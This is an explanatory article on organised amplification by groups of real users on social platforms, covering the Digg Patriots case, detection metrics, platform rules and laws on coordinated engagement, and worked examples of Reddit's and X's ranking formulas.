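# Coordinated amplification by organised groups of real users on social platforms, and how platforms detect it

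## What organised amplification by real users is

Organised amplification is the practice of liking, commenting on, sharing or voting for a post by prior agreement, so that a social platform shows it to more people. The groups described here consist of real people using their own accounts, not bots (accounts run by software), invented personas or hijacked accounts. They usually make their agreements in a private chat or on a mailing list, where the platform cannot see them. Good records of such groups are therefore rare, so a group that operated in 2009 and 2010 on a now half-forgotten website is still worth knowing about.

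### The Digg Patriots

Digg, which launched in 2004, was a "social news" site where users submitted links to articles and voted each other's links up (a "digg") or down (a "bury"). An algorithm ranked the links by these votes and other factors such as recency and comments, and the top links reached the front page. The site had about 30 million visitors a month. In May 2009, two conservative users who thought Digg leaned left started a private Yahoo mailing list called the Digg Patriots and invited people they trusted. Peterson (2013) studied an archive of the list for his MIT master's thesis, *User-Generated Censorship*. He counted at least 54 members, who exchanged almost 13,000 messages in 11 months and targeted almost 7,000 different links.

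When a member spotted a new link from a liberal user, they posted it to the list, and the others buried it and wrote back to confirm. Members also voted up one another's submissions. R.J. Carter, a member who answered Peterson's questions, explained that they hurried because a mass of early burials kept a link off the front page, while the same number spread over a longer time would not have. Members came to believe that comments also pushed a link up, so they tried to avoid commenting on liberal posts, which many found hard, and to start conversations under their own.

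The group also got votes from people outside its list. Digg let two users become "mutuals", who could easily see each other's submissions, and the group's chief tactician chose his by how early and how reliably they voted for him. One was a feminist environmentalist, whose beliefs he said he didn't care about at all. Some of the votes for conservative stories therefore came from people who did not share the group's politics and were just returning a favour.

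The group's most active member voted for some 76,000 links in about 16 months and submitted over 1,600 articles, a fifth of which reached the front page. Larger claims about the group's effect are less certain. PR Watch's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content* repeated the allegation that the group could bury more than 90 per cent of liberal users' content within one to three hours. Peterson could find no Digg data from the period to test the group's effect, and was unsure what baseline he would have used if he had. The group's messages cast doubt on the 90 per cent figure. Members complained that stories they thought they had buried had reappeared, and their most active voter wrote that the group was too small and too weak to do the job alone.

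Digg's terms forbade organised efforts to influence the rankings, and the members knew it. When a progressive blogger exposed them on 5 August 2010, the company was already planning a redesign that would remove the bury button and mutuals. The redesign was partly meant to stop group burying, and members were already preparing to leave.

The blogger behind the archive was the group's most hated opponent on Digg and had himself published guides for progressives on using mutuals. Accounts of how he got the messages conflict. He told Peterson that a disaffected member had leaked them, Carter accused the investigators of hacking his account, and Gawker's *Is Digg Being Hijacked by a Right-Wing Fringe Group?* reported that the blogger had joined the group undercover. The archive also held fewer than half of the 30,000 to 40,000 messages that he said existed. Still, the former members who wrote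 to Peterson in 2013 described the same group doing the same things, and Carter was proud of it, so the archive's general picture seems reliable. According to PR Watch, some members ran more than one account, so the case is not a pure example of organised amplification by real users.

### Why a platform treats a like as evidence

Digg was an early example of engagement-based ranking, which scores posts by the likes, comments, shares and similar signals that a platform has observed or predicts, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. More people then see those posts and some of them engage, which raises the scores again, so a small early push can matter more than a large late one. *Who's in the Gang?* (Weber and Neumann, 2020) lists Facebook's reactions, Tumblr's hearts and Reddit's up and down votes as equivalents of the like.

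Platforms can't observe interest directly, so they record button presses, which usually mean that the person liked what they saw. Adding up the presses to measure interest also assumes that people pressed independently of one another. Peterson connects this assumption to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose 101 voters each judge a link correctly 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel. If they all follow one voter's instruction, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, because the other 100 votes add no information even though they still count towards the displayed total.

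Votes are a noisy measure of quality even without organised groups, because users copy their friends and miss good things. Peterson cites research by Kristina Lerman showing that friendship networks on Digg strongly affected how many votes a story got, and a study of Reddit in which Eric Gilbert found that over 52 per cent of the links that became popular had flopped when first posted. An organised group adds a bias of its own choosing, and the existing noise makes the effect of that bias harder to isolate.

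### Coordination, authenticity and amplification

People who write about this subject often run three ideas together, and most of the confusion about real-user groups starts there.

Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed the research and found that most authors either borrow Facebook's 2018 term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" or define coordination by what their detection method measures, such as accounts taking the same action within minutes of each other. The survey's own definition, in the wording of Mannocci (2024), is "a group of users who perform synergic actions in pursuit of an intent". "Synergic" means that the actions reinforce one another and can achieve more together than they would separately. The intent may be unspoken, so fans of a singer who push the same song on the same evening are coordinating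 under this definition even if nobody proposed it. Organised amplification is narrower because it requires a prior agreement.

Mannocci and colleagues judge authenticity by how actors present themselves to outsiders. People who portray themselves accurately are authentic, however tightly they coordinate, while a bot or a state employee posing as a Texan housewife is inauthentic. Most of the Digg Patriots pass this test, but their votes could still be insincere. One member, asking for help in getting articles to the front page, reminded the list that she had spent months voting for her mutuals' "TRASH". A check on accounts cannot detect such votes, because her account was genuine.

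Some researchers include deception in the definition. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, study orchestrated activity by multiple accounts that aims both to make content more visible and to deceive audiences. Milzner, Thiele and Gong (2025), in *Just the tip of the iceberg?*, use a similar definition in their review of 83 studies. Whether this definition covers a group of real users depends on what counts as deception. A fan club that publicly announces a day of mass sharing is open about its coordination, but if a group keeps its agreement secret, people can mistake its coordinated likes for spontaneous popularity, even though every like comes from a real user. The secret group seems to fit the definition, but a reader who thinks deception requires false identities will disagree.

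Amplification makes content more visible. Groups can do this by reposting content heavily so that it appears popular, which Weber and Neumann call "boost", but a single celebrity can also amplify a post by sharing it once. Burying a link, or pushing it down a front page, amplifies its rivals because places on the page are limited.

The three do not always occur together. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend, and many seats at the rally were empty. These were real people coordinating to inflate an attendance figure and block other bookings, and they had no post to promote. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's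 users. Someone who posts alone under an invented name, by contrast, is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone.

The survey describes any case of coordination along four dimensions: authenticity, harmfulness, orchestration and time-variance. Harmfulness is independent of authenticity. Hate groups can act openly under their own names, and participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from governments while pursuing ends that most observers would call harmless. Harm also depends on who is judging; the target of a boycott, for example, is likely to see it as harmful. Orchestration is the degree of planning and central control. Time-variance is how much the behaviour changes, since some spammers keep repeating one pattern while other campaigns adapt. On this scheme, the Digg Patriots were largely authentic, though people still disagree about how harmful they were. They planned their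 work through a shared list, had no leader who could compel anyone, and adapted quickly as they learned what moved the rankings.

### Bots, troll farms and hired accounts

Groups of real users differ from better-known forms of coordinated amplification in who runs each account. Software runs bot accounts, while one person may run many accounts and play a different character in each to look like a crowd. A troll farm employs staff to do this. The best-known is Russia's Internet Research Agency. Weber and Neumann analysed a set of its posts from 2016, which contained about 1.57 million tweets from 1,381 accounts.

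Fake engagement can also be bought cheaply. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers bought it on seven platforms in the autumn of 2025. According to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, about 252 euros bought over 100,000 likes, views and other engagements from more than 30,000 fake accounts, and most platforms had left the majority of the accounts active after four weeks. Platforms therefore struggle even when every account is fake, although VKontakte, the Russian network, removed 96 per cent of the fake accounts identified there. No comparable clean-up is possible when the accounts belong to the people using them, because there are no fake accounts to find.

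The line between organised real users and bots is not always clear. In early 2012 critics of the politician Ron Paul noticed that everything they posted on Reddit drew dozens of downvotes within minutes. A supporter of Paul's had written a program, LibertyBot, that automatically downvoted the critics from accounts that other supporters had enrolled. Peterson, who describes the case, calls it a botnet, which it was, but the accounts belonged to real people who had willingly enrolled them. Services that borrow users' accounts in this way are known as collusion networks.

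### Why people join, and who directs them

Members have roughly four kinds of motive. Some engage with other members' posts in return for the same, which is how an engagement pod works. Some work for pay. Some want to advance a political cause, and others want a favourite artist or team to succeed. One group can contain several of these motives. The Digg Patriots had a political purpose, relied on trading engagement with their mutuals, and kept some members because they enjoyed the fighting. One member told Peterson that the best thing he got out of Digg was the friends he made on the list.

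Campaigns vary in how they are directed, independently of motive. Drawing on work by Kate Starbird and colleagues, Weber and Neumann distinguish three types: orchestrated campaigns, which have central control; cultivated campaigns, which infiltrate an existing movement; and emergent campaigns, which arise from a shared ideology. Participants in cultivated campaigns are especially hard to judge, because a sincere activist may be spreading a message for an organiser she has never heard of. Mannocci and colleagues add the decentralised group, which plans together without a single authority. Their example is the retail investors who coordinated on Reddit in January 2021 to drive up GameStop's share price.

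When someone pays for a campaign, it may be hard to identify who ordered it. Daniel Thiele told the Weizenbaum Institute that campaigns are usually outsourced, so finding the accounts involved does not reveal the client. The same can happen with groups of real users, whose members may know which post to like but not who wants it liked.

### The detection problem

Coordination among real users is hard to detect because their accounts are genuine and can pass every test of genuineness. The agreement that would prove coordination is in a chat on another service. The platform has only a record that the same people engaged with the same posts, perhaps within minutes of each other.

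Lawful collective action leaves much the same record. Campaigners share a petition on the morning it opens, employees like their company's announcement, and fans respond all at once to a new single. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (2025) applied techniques built for finding inauthentic coordination to Facebook. The techniques, which could detect coordination but not its purpose, found deceptive influence operations, but mostly they found other activity, including media groups sharing news stories, activists sharing memes, and advertising networks promoting gambling and scams.

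Mannocci and colleagues therefore split the work into two tasks. Detection takes a set of users and their actions and picks out the groups that seem coordinated. Characterisation then tries to determine what kind of group each one is, for instance by computing a "bot score" for its members as an estimate of inauthenticity. This popular measure doesn't help to characterise groups of real users, because pod members and protesters should both score low. The Digg Patriots' opponent began to suspect an organisation when the site stopped behaving as he expected, but the text of the group's own messages proved it.

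Even knowing all the facts might not settle the dispute. In a later essay, *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, Peterson allows that the group could be seen as an outnumbered minority running a get-out-the-vote drive. On this view, Digg's demand for independent voting was not neutral, because it meant that the side with more users would always win. The argument has some force for the votes the group cast for its own stories. It is weaker for the burying, which took other people's links away from readers who might have wanted them, and weaker still for votes traded with people who did not care what they were voting for.

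### How researchers score a detector

Claims that a detection method "works" rest on a few measures. In an invented example that covers them, a platform has 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to an organised group, and a detector flags 60 accounts.

| | In the group | Not in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the group, here 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the group's accounts that the detector flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flagged, 20 out of 950, or about 2 per cent.

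A false-positive rate of about 2 per cent produces mostly false alarms when group members are rare. On a million accounts that include 500 group members, the same detector would catch 400 of them but also flag about 21,000 innocent people, so its precision would fall below 2 per cent. Organised groups are presumably a small minority on any large platform, which makes this situation typical.

Most detectors give each account a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The area under the curve that plots one against the other, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen group member scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and three outsiders score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the member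 scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, for an AUC of 0.83. The AUC doesn't account for how rare members are, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

All of these figures depend on ground truth, the labels that researchers take as correct. If ten of the 20 "innocent" accounts in the table were unidentified members, the true precision would be 83 per cent, not the published 67 per cent. Good labels are scarce for groups of real users, so researchers use substitutes. In their study of a regional Australian election, Weber and Neumann used 134 accounts of candidates and parties as ground truth, within a collection of 20,563 accounts. These labels are a sensible way to check whether a method finds people who probably work together, but they don't show which of the other 20,429 accounts were also working together.

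## What platform rules and laws forbid

Digg's terms forbade organised efforts to influence its rankings, so the Digg Patriots broke them even when using genuine accounts. The larger platforms that came later wrote their rules mainly against fake accounts, and were late and uneven in adding rules against coordination by real users. Published rules are poor evidence of how often a company enforces them.

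### Facebook's definition and its critics

In December 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, released a video explaining "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB), a phrase the company had been using for some months. He described it as several pages or people working together to deceive others about who they are or what they are doing, as quoted in *The Authenticity Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021), a guide for investigators published by the research group EU DisinfoLab. Beside the video, Gleicher (2018) listed a mix of past cases, including the removal of 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018, a ban on 20 individuals and organisations in Myanmar, and the removal of 559 Pages and 251 accounts for spam and CIB.

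Gleicher's explanation does not mention fake accounts, so read literally, it could cover a secret group of real users who act under their own identities but mislead others by passing off coordinated likes as spontaneous. Facebook soon ruled out that reading. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) wrote that the company would act against domestic, non-government campaigns as CIB when fake accounts were "central to the operation". Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) added the same condition to the definition of CIB.

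Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) covers only operations that depend on fake accounts, so a network made up only of real users falls outside it, however secretive or well organised the network is. When Facebook acts against a CIB operation, it removes the authentic accounts directly involved along with the fake ones.

The 2019 update also set out a less serious category, "inauthentic behavior", which covered spam and fake engagement that relied more on "inauthentic amplification" than on fake accounts. Penalties ranged from warnings and temporary restrictions to down-ranking and removal, and staff could apply them only under internally approved protocols. Gleicher reasoned that someone boosting their own posts at home might need a different response than a foreign government would. He also conceded that most of what manipulation campaigns share isn't provably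 false, and would be acceptable political speech if it came from "authentic audiences". He did not say what makes an audience authentic, so it is unclear whether a secret group of real users would qualify.

Critics complained that the idea of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) was vague. *Hoodwinked* (2020), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, called the policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery". Grégoire wrote that nobody had clearly defined CIB and that its meaning varied between platforms. His own guide acknowledges that CIB does not always rely on fake accounts, which contradicts the Facebook definition it quotes a few paragraphs earlier. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in Slate in July 2020 that coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree, so any line between acceptable and forbidden campaigns involves a judgement that platforms ought to explain. Facebook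 had counted more than 150 CIB campaigns in over 50 countries by May 2021, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

In an internal report on the groups that had organised on Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook staff admitted that the company had little policy on harm caused by real people acting together. BuzzFeed News published the report that April.

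### Meta's rules for real users

On 16 September 2021, Facebook (now Meta) announced a policy that Reuters described as a crackdown on "coordinated campaigns of real users" that cause harm (Culliford, 2021). In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) called the target "coordinated social harm" and defined it as networks of mainly authentic users organising to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that a tightly organised group can do far more damage than any one of its posts or accounts would suggest. Facebook would therefore act against the core of the network by reducing its reach or disabling its accounts, Pages and Groups.

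The first case was a network run by people associated with Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions. Its members used authentic and duplicate accounts to post and amplify health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. After repeatedly acting against individual posts, Facebook removed nearly 150 pages, accounts and groups, according to University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network* (2021). It also blocked the network's web domains, but did not ban all Querdenken content. Cliff Lampe, the professor named in the title, approved of the removal and compared the older approach of removing offenders one at a time to stamping on cockroaches.

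Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) described the policy as a move beyond Facebook's long reliance on "inauthenticity" to identify forbidden behaviour. That is right, but the policy instead requires that a group's members already be breaking the content rules. It therefore does not cover real users who secretly agree to boost posts that those rules allow.

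In December 2021, Meta reported its first removals under two further rules, against brigading and mass reporting. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) defined brigading as people working together to mass-comment, mass-post or engage in other repetitive mass behaviour "to harass others or silence them". Mass reporting is working together to file complaints that get an account or post wrongly taken down. The brigading case was a network in Italy and France that Meta linked to V_V, an anti-vaccination movement. Its members used authentic, duplicate and fake accounts to flood the posts of doctors, journalists, officials and news outlets with comments. The mass-reporting network was in Vietnam, where members used mainly authentic and duplicate accounts to file hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government.

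These rules cover only attacks, so two hundred people who post hostile comments under a doctor's video are brigading, but they wouldn't be if they posted praise under a friend's video, even though the comments may raise either video in the ranking. A counter-speech group, which organises civil replies to hateful comments, falls outside the rules only because of its purpose. The Digg Patriots' downvoting to bury links would be harder to classify, because hiding other people's links is close to silencing them, but a downvote isn't obviously harassment.

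### The wording in 2026

Meta's main rule has since become even less applicable to real users. As of November 2026, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* covers deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals". Assets include accounts, Pages and Groups. A pod of real users meets neither part of that description, because its accounts are genuine and each belongs to a different person.

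Earlier versions of Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour were broader. When Meta first gave the subject its own section, it forbade using any Facebook or Instagram account to mislead "people or Facebook" about the popularity of content. A pod that secretly traded likes fitted that wording quite well. A later version limited the popularity clause to inauthentic assets and added a ban on "Inauthentic Engagement" from networks of them. The 2026 text omits both, as well as an earlier sentence against artificially boosting the popularity of content. Meta's separate rule for advertisers, *Inauthentic behaviour*, still mentions popularity, but only where the advertiser uses inauthentic assets. Meta may have thought that traded likes belonged under spam.

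Meta's *Spam* standard is now its closest rule to a ban on pods. It forbids selling, buying or exchanging things for engagement such as likes, shares and follows, even when the accounts are real and nobody is deceived. It is unclear whether trading a like for a like counts, since the standard's examples, a cash prize draw and a free iPhone, both have monetary value. The standard also exempts "cross promotion that is not triggered by payment to a third party", which could cover two bakers who recommend each other's pages or a pod with two hundred members. A very active pod member might break a separate clause that bans engaging with content "at very high frequencies", whether by hand or automatically.

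X's rules are much plainer. *Authenticity* (2025) forbids "coordinating to exchange engagement" in any feature, including likes, polls, replies and reposts. It also forbids coordinating with others, or paying them, to inflate an account's metrics. It permits "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause, as long as nobody breaks another rule. A pod of people selling coaching courses clearly breaks these rules. The Digg Patriots would have fitted the descriptions of both forbidden and permitted coordination, because they inflated the numbers to promote a cause.

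LinkedIn's Professional Community Policies have told members not to agree ahead of time to like or re-share each other's content, which nearly defines an engagement pod. Reddit has gone further. Its help page on vote manipulation has long listed forming or joining a group that votes together as cheating, whether the members vote by hand or by software. This rule applies even without payment, return favours or false identities, so it comes closest to Digg's old rule.

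YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* treats engagement as legitimate when a human user's "primary intent is to authentically interact with the content", and as illegitimate when it results from coercion or deception or when its "sole purpose" is financial gain. Creators may ask viewers to like and subscribe, but may not offer to subscribe to another channel in exchange for a subscription to their own. YouTube's *Spam Policy* lists coordinated "sub-for-sub" schemes as an example of engagement manipulation, along with bots, coercion and rewards for likes.

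TikTok's short rule has the broadest wording and is the hardest to apply to a particular group. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the version in force from 13 September 2025, which bans accounts that "mislead or try to manipulate our platform" and the trade of services that artificially boost engagement. A new version took effect on 24 September 2026, but the changes listed in ConductAtlas's automated summary concern regulated goods. Older versions were more specific. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) made posts with "like-for-like" promises ineligible for the For You feed, where TikTok recommends videos, but did not order their removal. TikTok (2024) listed "manipulating engagement signals to amplify the reach of certain content" among the behaviours for which it would ban an account. The guidelines that TikTok filed with California also forbid encouraging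 others to leave abusive comments or falsely report an account.

| Platform | What real users may not do | What triggers the rule | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Sell, buy or exchange things for engagement; brigade; mass-report | Exchange or payment; harm, for brigading and mass reporting | Account restrictions; removal of whole networks |
| X | Exchange engagement; coordinate to inflate metrics | Reciprocity, payment or coordinated inflation | Reduced reach, loss of features, locked accounts, suspension |
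| YouTube | Trade subscriptions; reward people for engagement | Reciprocity, reward, coercion, deception or a purely financial motive | Uncounted traffic, removal of videos, termination after three strikes in 90 days |
| TikTok | Manipulate the platform; trade in engagement services | Manipulation or trade | In the 2024 version, removal of fake likes and followers, loss of recommendation, account bans |
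| Reddit | Vote as a group | Group voting itself | Account bans |
| LinkedIn | Agree in advance to like or re-share each other's posts | Prior agreement and reciprocity | Reduced visibility, removal of posts, account restrictions |

A group acting on the same agreement could thus be cheating on Reddit, breaking the rules on LinkedIn and possibly breaking none on Facebook. Meta's own rules are also inconsistent. The clause against misusing the reporting system now covers only people who use inauthentic assets, which would seem to miss much of the Vietnamese network. Yet Meta's security page in March 2026 defined both brigading and mass reporting without reference to fake accounts.

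### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 imposes duties on platforms and does not ban pods. Article 34 requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" of its service, such as those to elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights. The company must analyse how "intentional manipulation" of the service, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation", affects those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable and proportionate measures in response. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties.

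Inauthentic use and automation are only examples in that text, so the duty seems to cover real users who agree to manipulate a ranking. But their coordination matters only to the extent that it contributes to one of the systemic risks. That would include a group spreading a false rumour about polling stations, but hardly a pod of travel influencers. Platforms must also consider how widely and quickly their services can spread material that breaks their own terms, so the wording of those terms has some legal weight.

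The EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation comes closer to naming organised groups. Its list of manipulative behaviour includes user conduct that aims to artificially amplify the reach of disinformation or its apparent public support. This covers real accounts as well as fake ones, but the code applies only to disinformation. In December 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act over its handling of manipulation risks around Romania's presidential election.

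American law treats fake engagement as a consumer protection issue. In August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials that also bans selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, likes and views. The ban applies only if the seller or buyer knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if people can use them to materially misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

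Marit Hinnosaar and Toomas Hinnosaar, economists who study engagement pods on Instagram, say that the rule does not directly cover pods. Its definition of "fake" includes indicators that come from bots, invented people and hijacked accounts, and those that otherwise do not reflect a real person's "activities, opinions, findings, or experiences". A pod member's like reflects a real person's activity, since she pressed the button, though it may not reflect her opinion. If reflecting one item on that list is enough, the like isn't fake. A prosecutor could argue the opposite, but would also have to show that somebody had bought, sold, procured or distributed the likes, and that the purpose was commercial. The commercial requirement excludes a purely political group like the Digg Patriots from the rule.

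### What has to be inauthentic

The differences in wording reflect a disagreement about what is false when real people agree to amplify a post. It might be the account, the opinion that a like expresses, the impression that each person acted independently, or the motive. A campaign that Twitter penalised in 2020 helps to compare these possibilities.

In early 2020, Twitter's rules banned coordinating with or paying others to amplify content artificially, even if each person used only one account. Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the US Democratic presidential nomination had hired hundreds of people in California as "deputy field organizers", at $2,500 a month, to promote him to their friends by text message and on their own social media accounts. Many posted the campaign's suggested wording unchanged. In February 2020, after the Los Angeles Times asked about the identical posts, Twitter suspended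 about 70 accounts. Some suspensions were permanent, while other users could return if they showed that they controlled their accounts. The campaign replied that it asked its organisers to identify themselves as working for Bloomberg and had not meant to mislead anyone.

Three invented cases are useful to compare. Fans of a singer announce that they will all play her new single on repeat over its first weekend to lift it up the charts. A firm emails its staff a link to a product announcement and asks them to share it. A union uses its public page to ask members to share a post about a pay dispute.

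If a rule requires only that accounts be authentic, none of these people break it, including Bloomberg's organisers once they had proved that the accounts were theirs. Meta's current standard on inauthentic behaviour takes this position. It is easy to state and allows ordinary campaigning, but it also allows every pod. Grégoire acknowledges that authenticity checks examine accounts one at a time and cannot address coordination.

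Defining the deception as an insincere opinion fits pods much better. The Digg Patriot who voted for her mutuals' "trash" was expressing an opinion she did not hold. The fans believe what they post, and so do most of the union members, though a few may share the post only out of loyalty. Some of the firm's staff will be proud, some indifferent and some nervous. Bloomberg's organisers may have been admirers who were glad to find paid work, or people who needed $2,500, so the same copied sentence could be sincere when one organiser posted it and insincere when another did. A platform cannot tell them apart, and most users would probably not want it to try.

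The appearance of independence comes closer to explaining what goes wrong in a ranking, which treats a hundred likes as a hundred separate judgements. If a rule forbids only misleading other users, openness is a defence. The fans and the union announced what they were doing, the staff are not at fault if their profiles name their employer, and an organiser who wrote "I work for Mike Bloomberg" deceived nobody. But a chart still counts each of the fans' plays as a separate choice, even when the plan is public. Facebook's older wording covered misleading "people or Facebook", and TikTok defined covert influence operations as networks that mislead "people or our systems". If misleading the system is enough, all four groups are at fault, along with anyone who has ever emailed friends to ask them to like something, which seems far too much to forbid.

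YouTube's test of motive covers some cases that the others miss. A fan who plays the single all night with the sound off may love the song, but her primary intent is to raise the count. Staff who share a post because they fear for their jobs are engaging under something like coercion, unlike colleagues who share it happily. The test is weaker on money, because engagement is illegitimate if financial gain is its sole purpose, and a paid organiser who also likes the candidate has two purposes. The union's members want higher pay, but nobody is paying them to share the post.

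Motives, like opinions, are hard to observe. Payment and reciprocity leave evidence, such as messages, invoices or a pattern of returned favours, which may be why most platforms now base their rules on them. Such rules prohibit what Bloomberg's organisers and the ordinary pod do, but allow what the fans and the union do. It is unclear whether they cover the staff, who draw a salary but are not paid to share posts. LinkedIn forbids advance agreements to re-share each other's content, yet it has also given companies a button that notifies employees of a new post. For a product announcement, the FTC's guidance on endorsements is more sensible than a ban. It says that employees who recommend their employer's products should disclose that they work there.

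A rule against paid or reciprocal engagement doesn't cover an unpaid group that secretly agrees to promote its cause, unless the platform forbids group voting outright, as Reddit does. Twitter's 2019 wording could cover such a group because it prohibited coordination even without payment. X's *California Terms of Service Report* said that merging the company's older policies into the Authenticity rule had not changed their language, but the rule's April 2025 text no longer includes the phrase about people who use only one account.

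### The free-association objection

People without money or fame have mostly made themselves heard by acting together, usually after planning in private. A rule against coordination therefore falls hardest on people who have no other way to get attention, while a celebrity can publicise a post alone. Network rules also draw complaints of guilt by association, because a person can lose her account over whom she associates with, even if her own posts would have earned only a warning. When Facebook removed the Querdenken network, critics in Germany also asked why a private company should decide what harms society.

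Facebook acknowledged the problem from the start. SpaceDaily quoted David Agranovich, the company's director of threat disruption, telling reporters that Facebook had to distinguish "people who organically come together to organize for social change" from adversarial networks that can cause social harm. Gleicher added that enforcement would concentrate on the core of a network and leave other Querdenken content up. X addresses the problem by explicitly allowing users to coordinate for a cause.

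The reply is reasonable as a statement of intent, but "organically" does not separate the two groups. Querdenken was a real movement whose members believed what they posted, and many admirable movements have had a disciplined core. The removed network differed because its members kept breaking the rules on violence, hatred and health. That is a defensible place to draw the line, but it makes whether coordination is an offence under the 2021 policy depend on what the members say, whereas Gleicher wrote in 2019 that Facebook acted on behaviour and not on who the actors were or what they said.

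The objection is weaker against rules on traded or paid engagement. A member of an engagement pod who has to like forty posts a day to keep her place is not joining others to express a shared view, and she remains free to say what she likes about the posts. The objection applies more strongly to Reddit's rule, which covers people who vote together out of conviction.

In the United States, the constitutional right of association restrains governments, not private companies, so users there depend largely on what each platform chooses to allow. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more protection. Article 14 requires platforms to apply their terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights, and Article 17 requires them to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote posts or suspend accounts.

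## Models and simulations of what a group can gain

Rules against organised engagement are based on the assumption that a small group can win a large audience with a few votes. This depends on the ranking formula, which most platforms keep secret. Reddit and X are partial exceptions. For other platforms, economists and computer scientists have used models, simplified descriptions of a platform that they solve on paper or run on a computer.

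### Ten votes in Reddit's old formula

Reddit used to publish the code behind its "hot" ranking, which ordered links by votes and age. It stopped updating its public code in 2017, so the formula is historical, but it is short enough to work through by hand. For a link with more upvotes than downvotes, the version on Coderwall comes to:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000)

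The clock starts at a fixed moment in December 2005, so a newer link begins with a higher score. A link gets one more point for every 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later it is posted. The logarithm adds nothing for a single vote, one point for ten votes and two points for a hundred. The first ten votes therefore raise the score as much as posting 12.5 hours later would, and the next ninety add only one more point.

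Suppose nine friends agree to vote for a link. If it has one vote so far, they lift it to ten, which puts it level with a one-vote link posted 12.5 hours later. If it already has 100 votes, their nine votes offset only about 28 minutes of later posting, and if it has 1,000, about three minutes. A small group could therefore help an unnoticed link far more than a popular one.

Early votes help a link more because newer links keep coming in, even though the formula gives a vote the same weight whenever it arrives. A link that reaches ten votes within an hour of posting stays visible ahead of newer links with one vote for another 11.5 hours, compared with half an hour for a link that takes 12 hours to collect the same votes.

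Giving later votes less weight makes sense if people vote independently. Miller's *Deriving the Reddit Formula* estimates the chance that a reader will vote for a link as (upvotes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2). The estimate is 50 per cent with no votes, 92 per cent after ten upvotes and 99 per cent after a hundred, so the first ten provide most of the information. Ten friends who agree to upvote a link provide hardly any information, but they raise it as far as ten independent voters would.

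Copies of the code treat downvotes differently, which affects how much damage a brigade could do. In Coderwall's copy, the formula subtracts the clock term when downvotes outnumber upvotes. At the start of 2015 that term was about 6,400 points, so two opponents could push a new link that had one upvote below every link with a positive score. In an adapted copy that Blender hosts, only the vote term changes sign, so ten net downvotes lower a link as much as posting it 12.5 hours earlier would, before an extra penalty added in the adaptation.

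### Replies, likes and reposts in X's code

X's current code ranks posts separately for each viewer. A machine-learning model estimates the chance that the viewer will like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The code multiplies each chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 version, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight is 5 and the other two are unchanged. The table applies both sets of weights to one viewer, using invented probabilities.

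| Action | Predicted chance | 2023 weight | Points in 2023 | August 2026 weight | Points in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Repost | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 1% | 13.5 | 0.135 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.205 | | 0.12 |

A reply's weight fell from 27 times that of a like to ten times. The largest weight that Hutchinson (2026) took from a Business Insider report was 20, for copying a post's link to share it (*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*). By early December a like had a weight of 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

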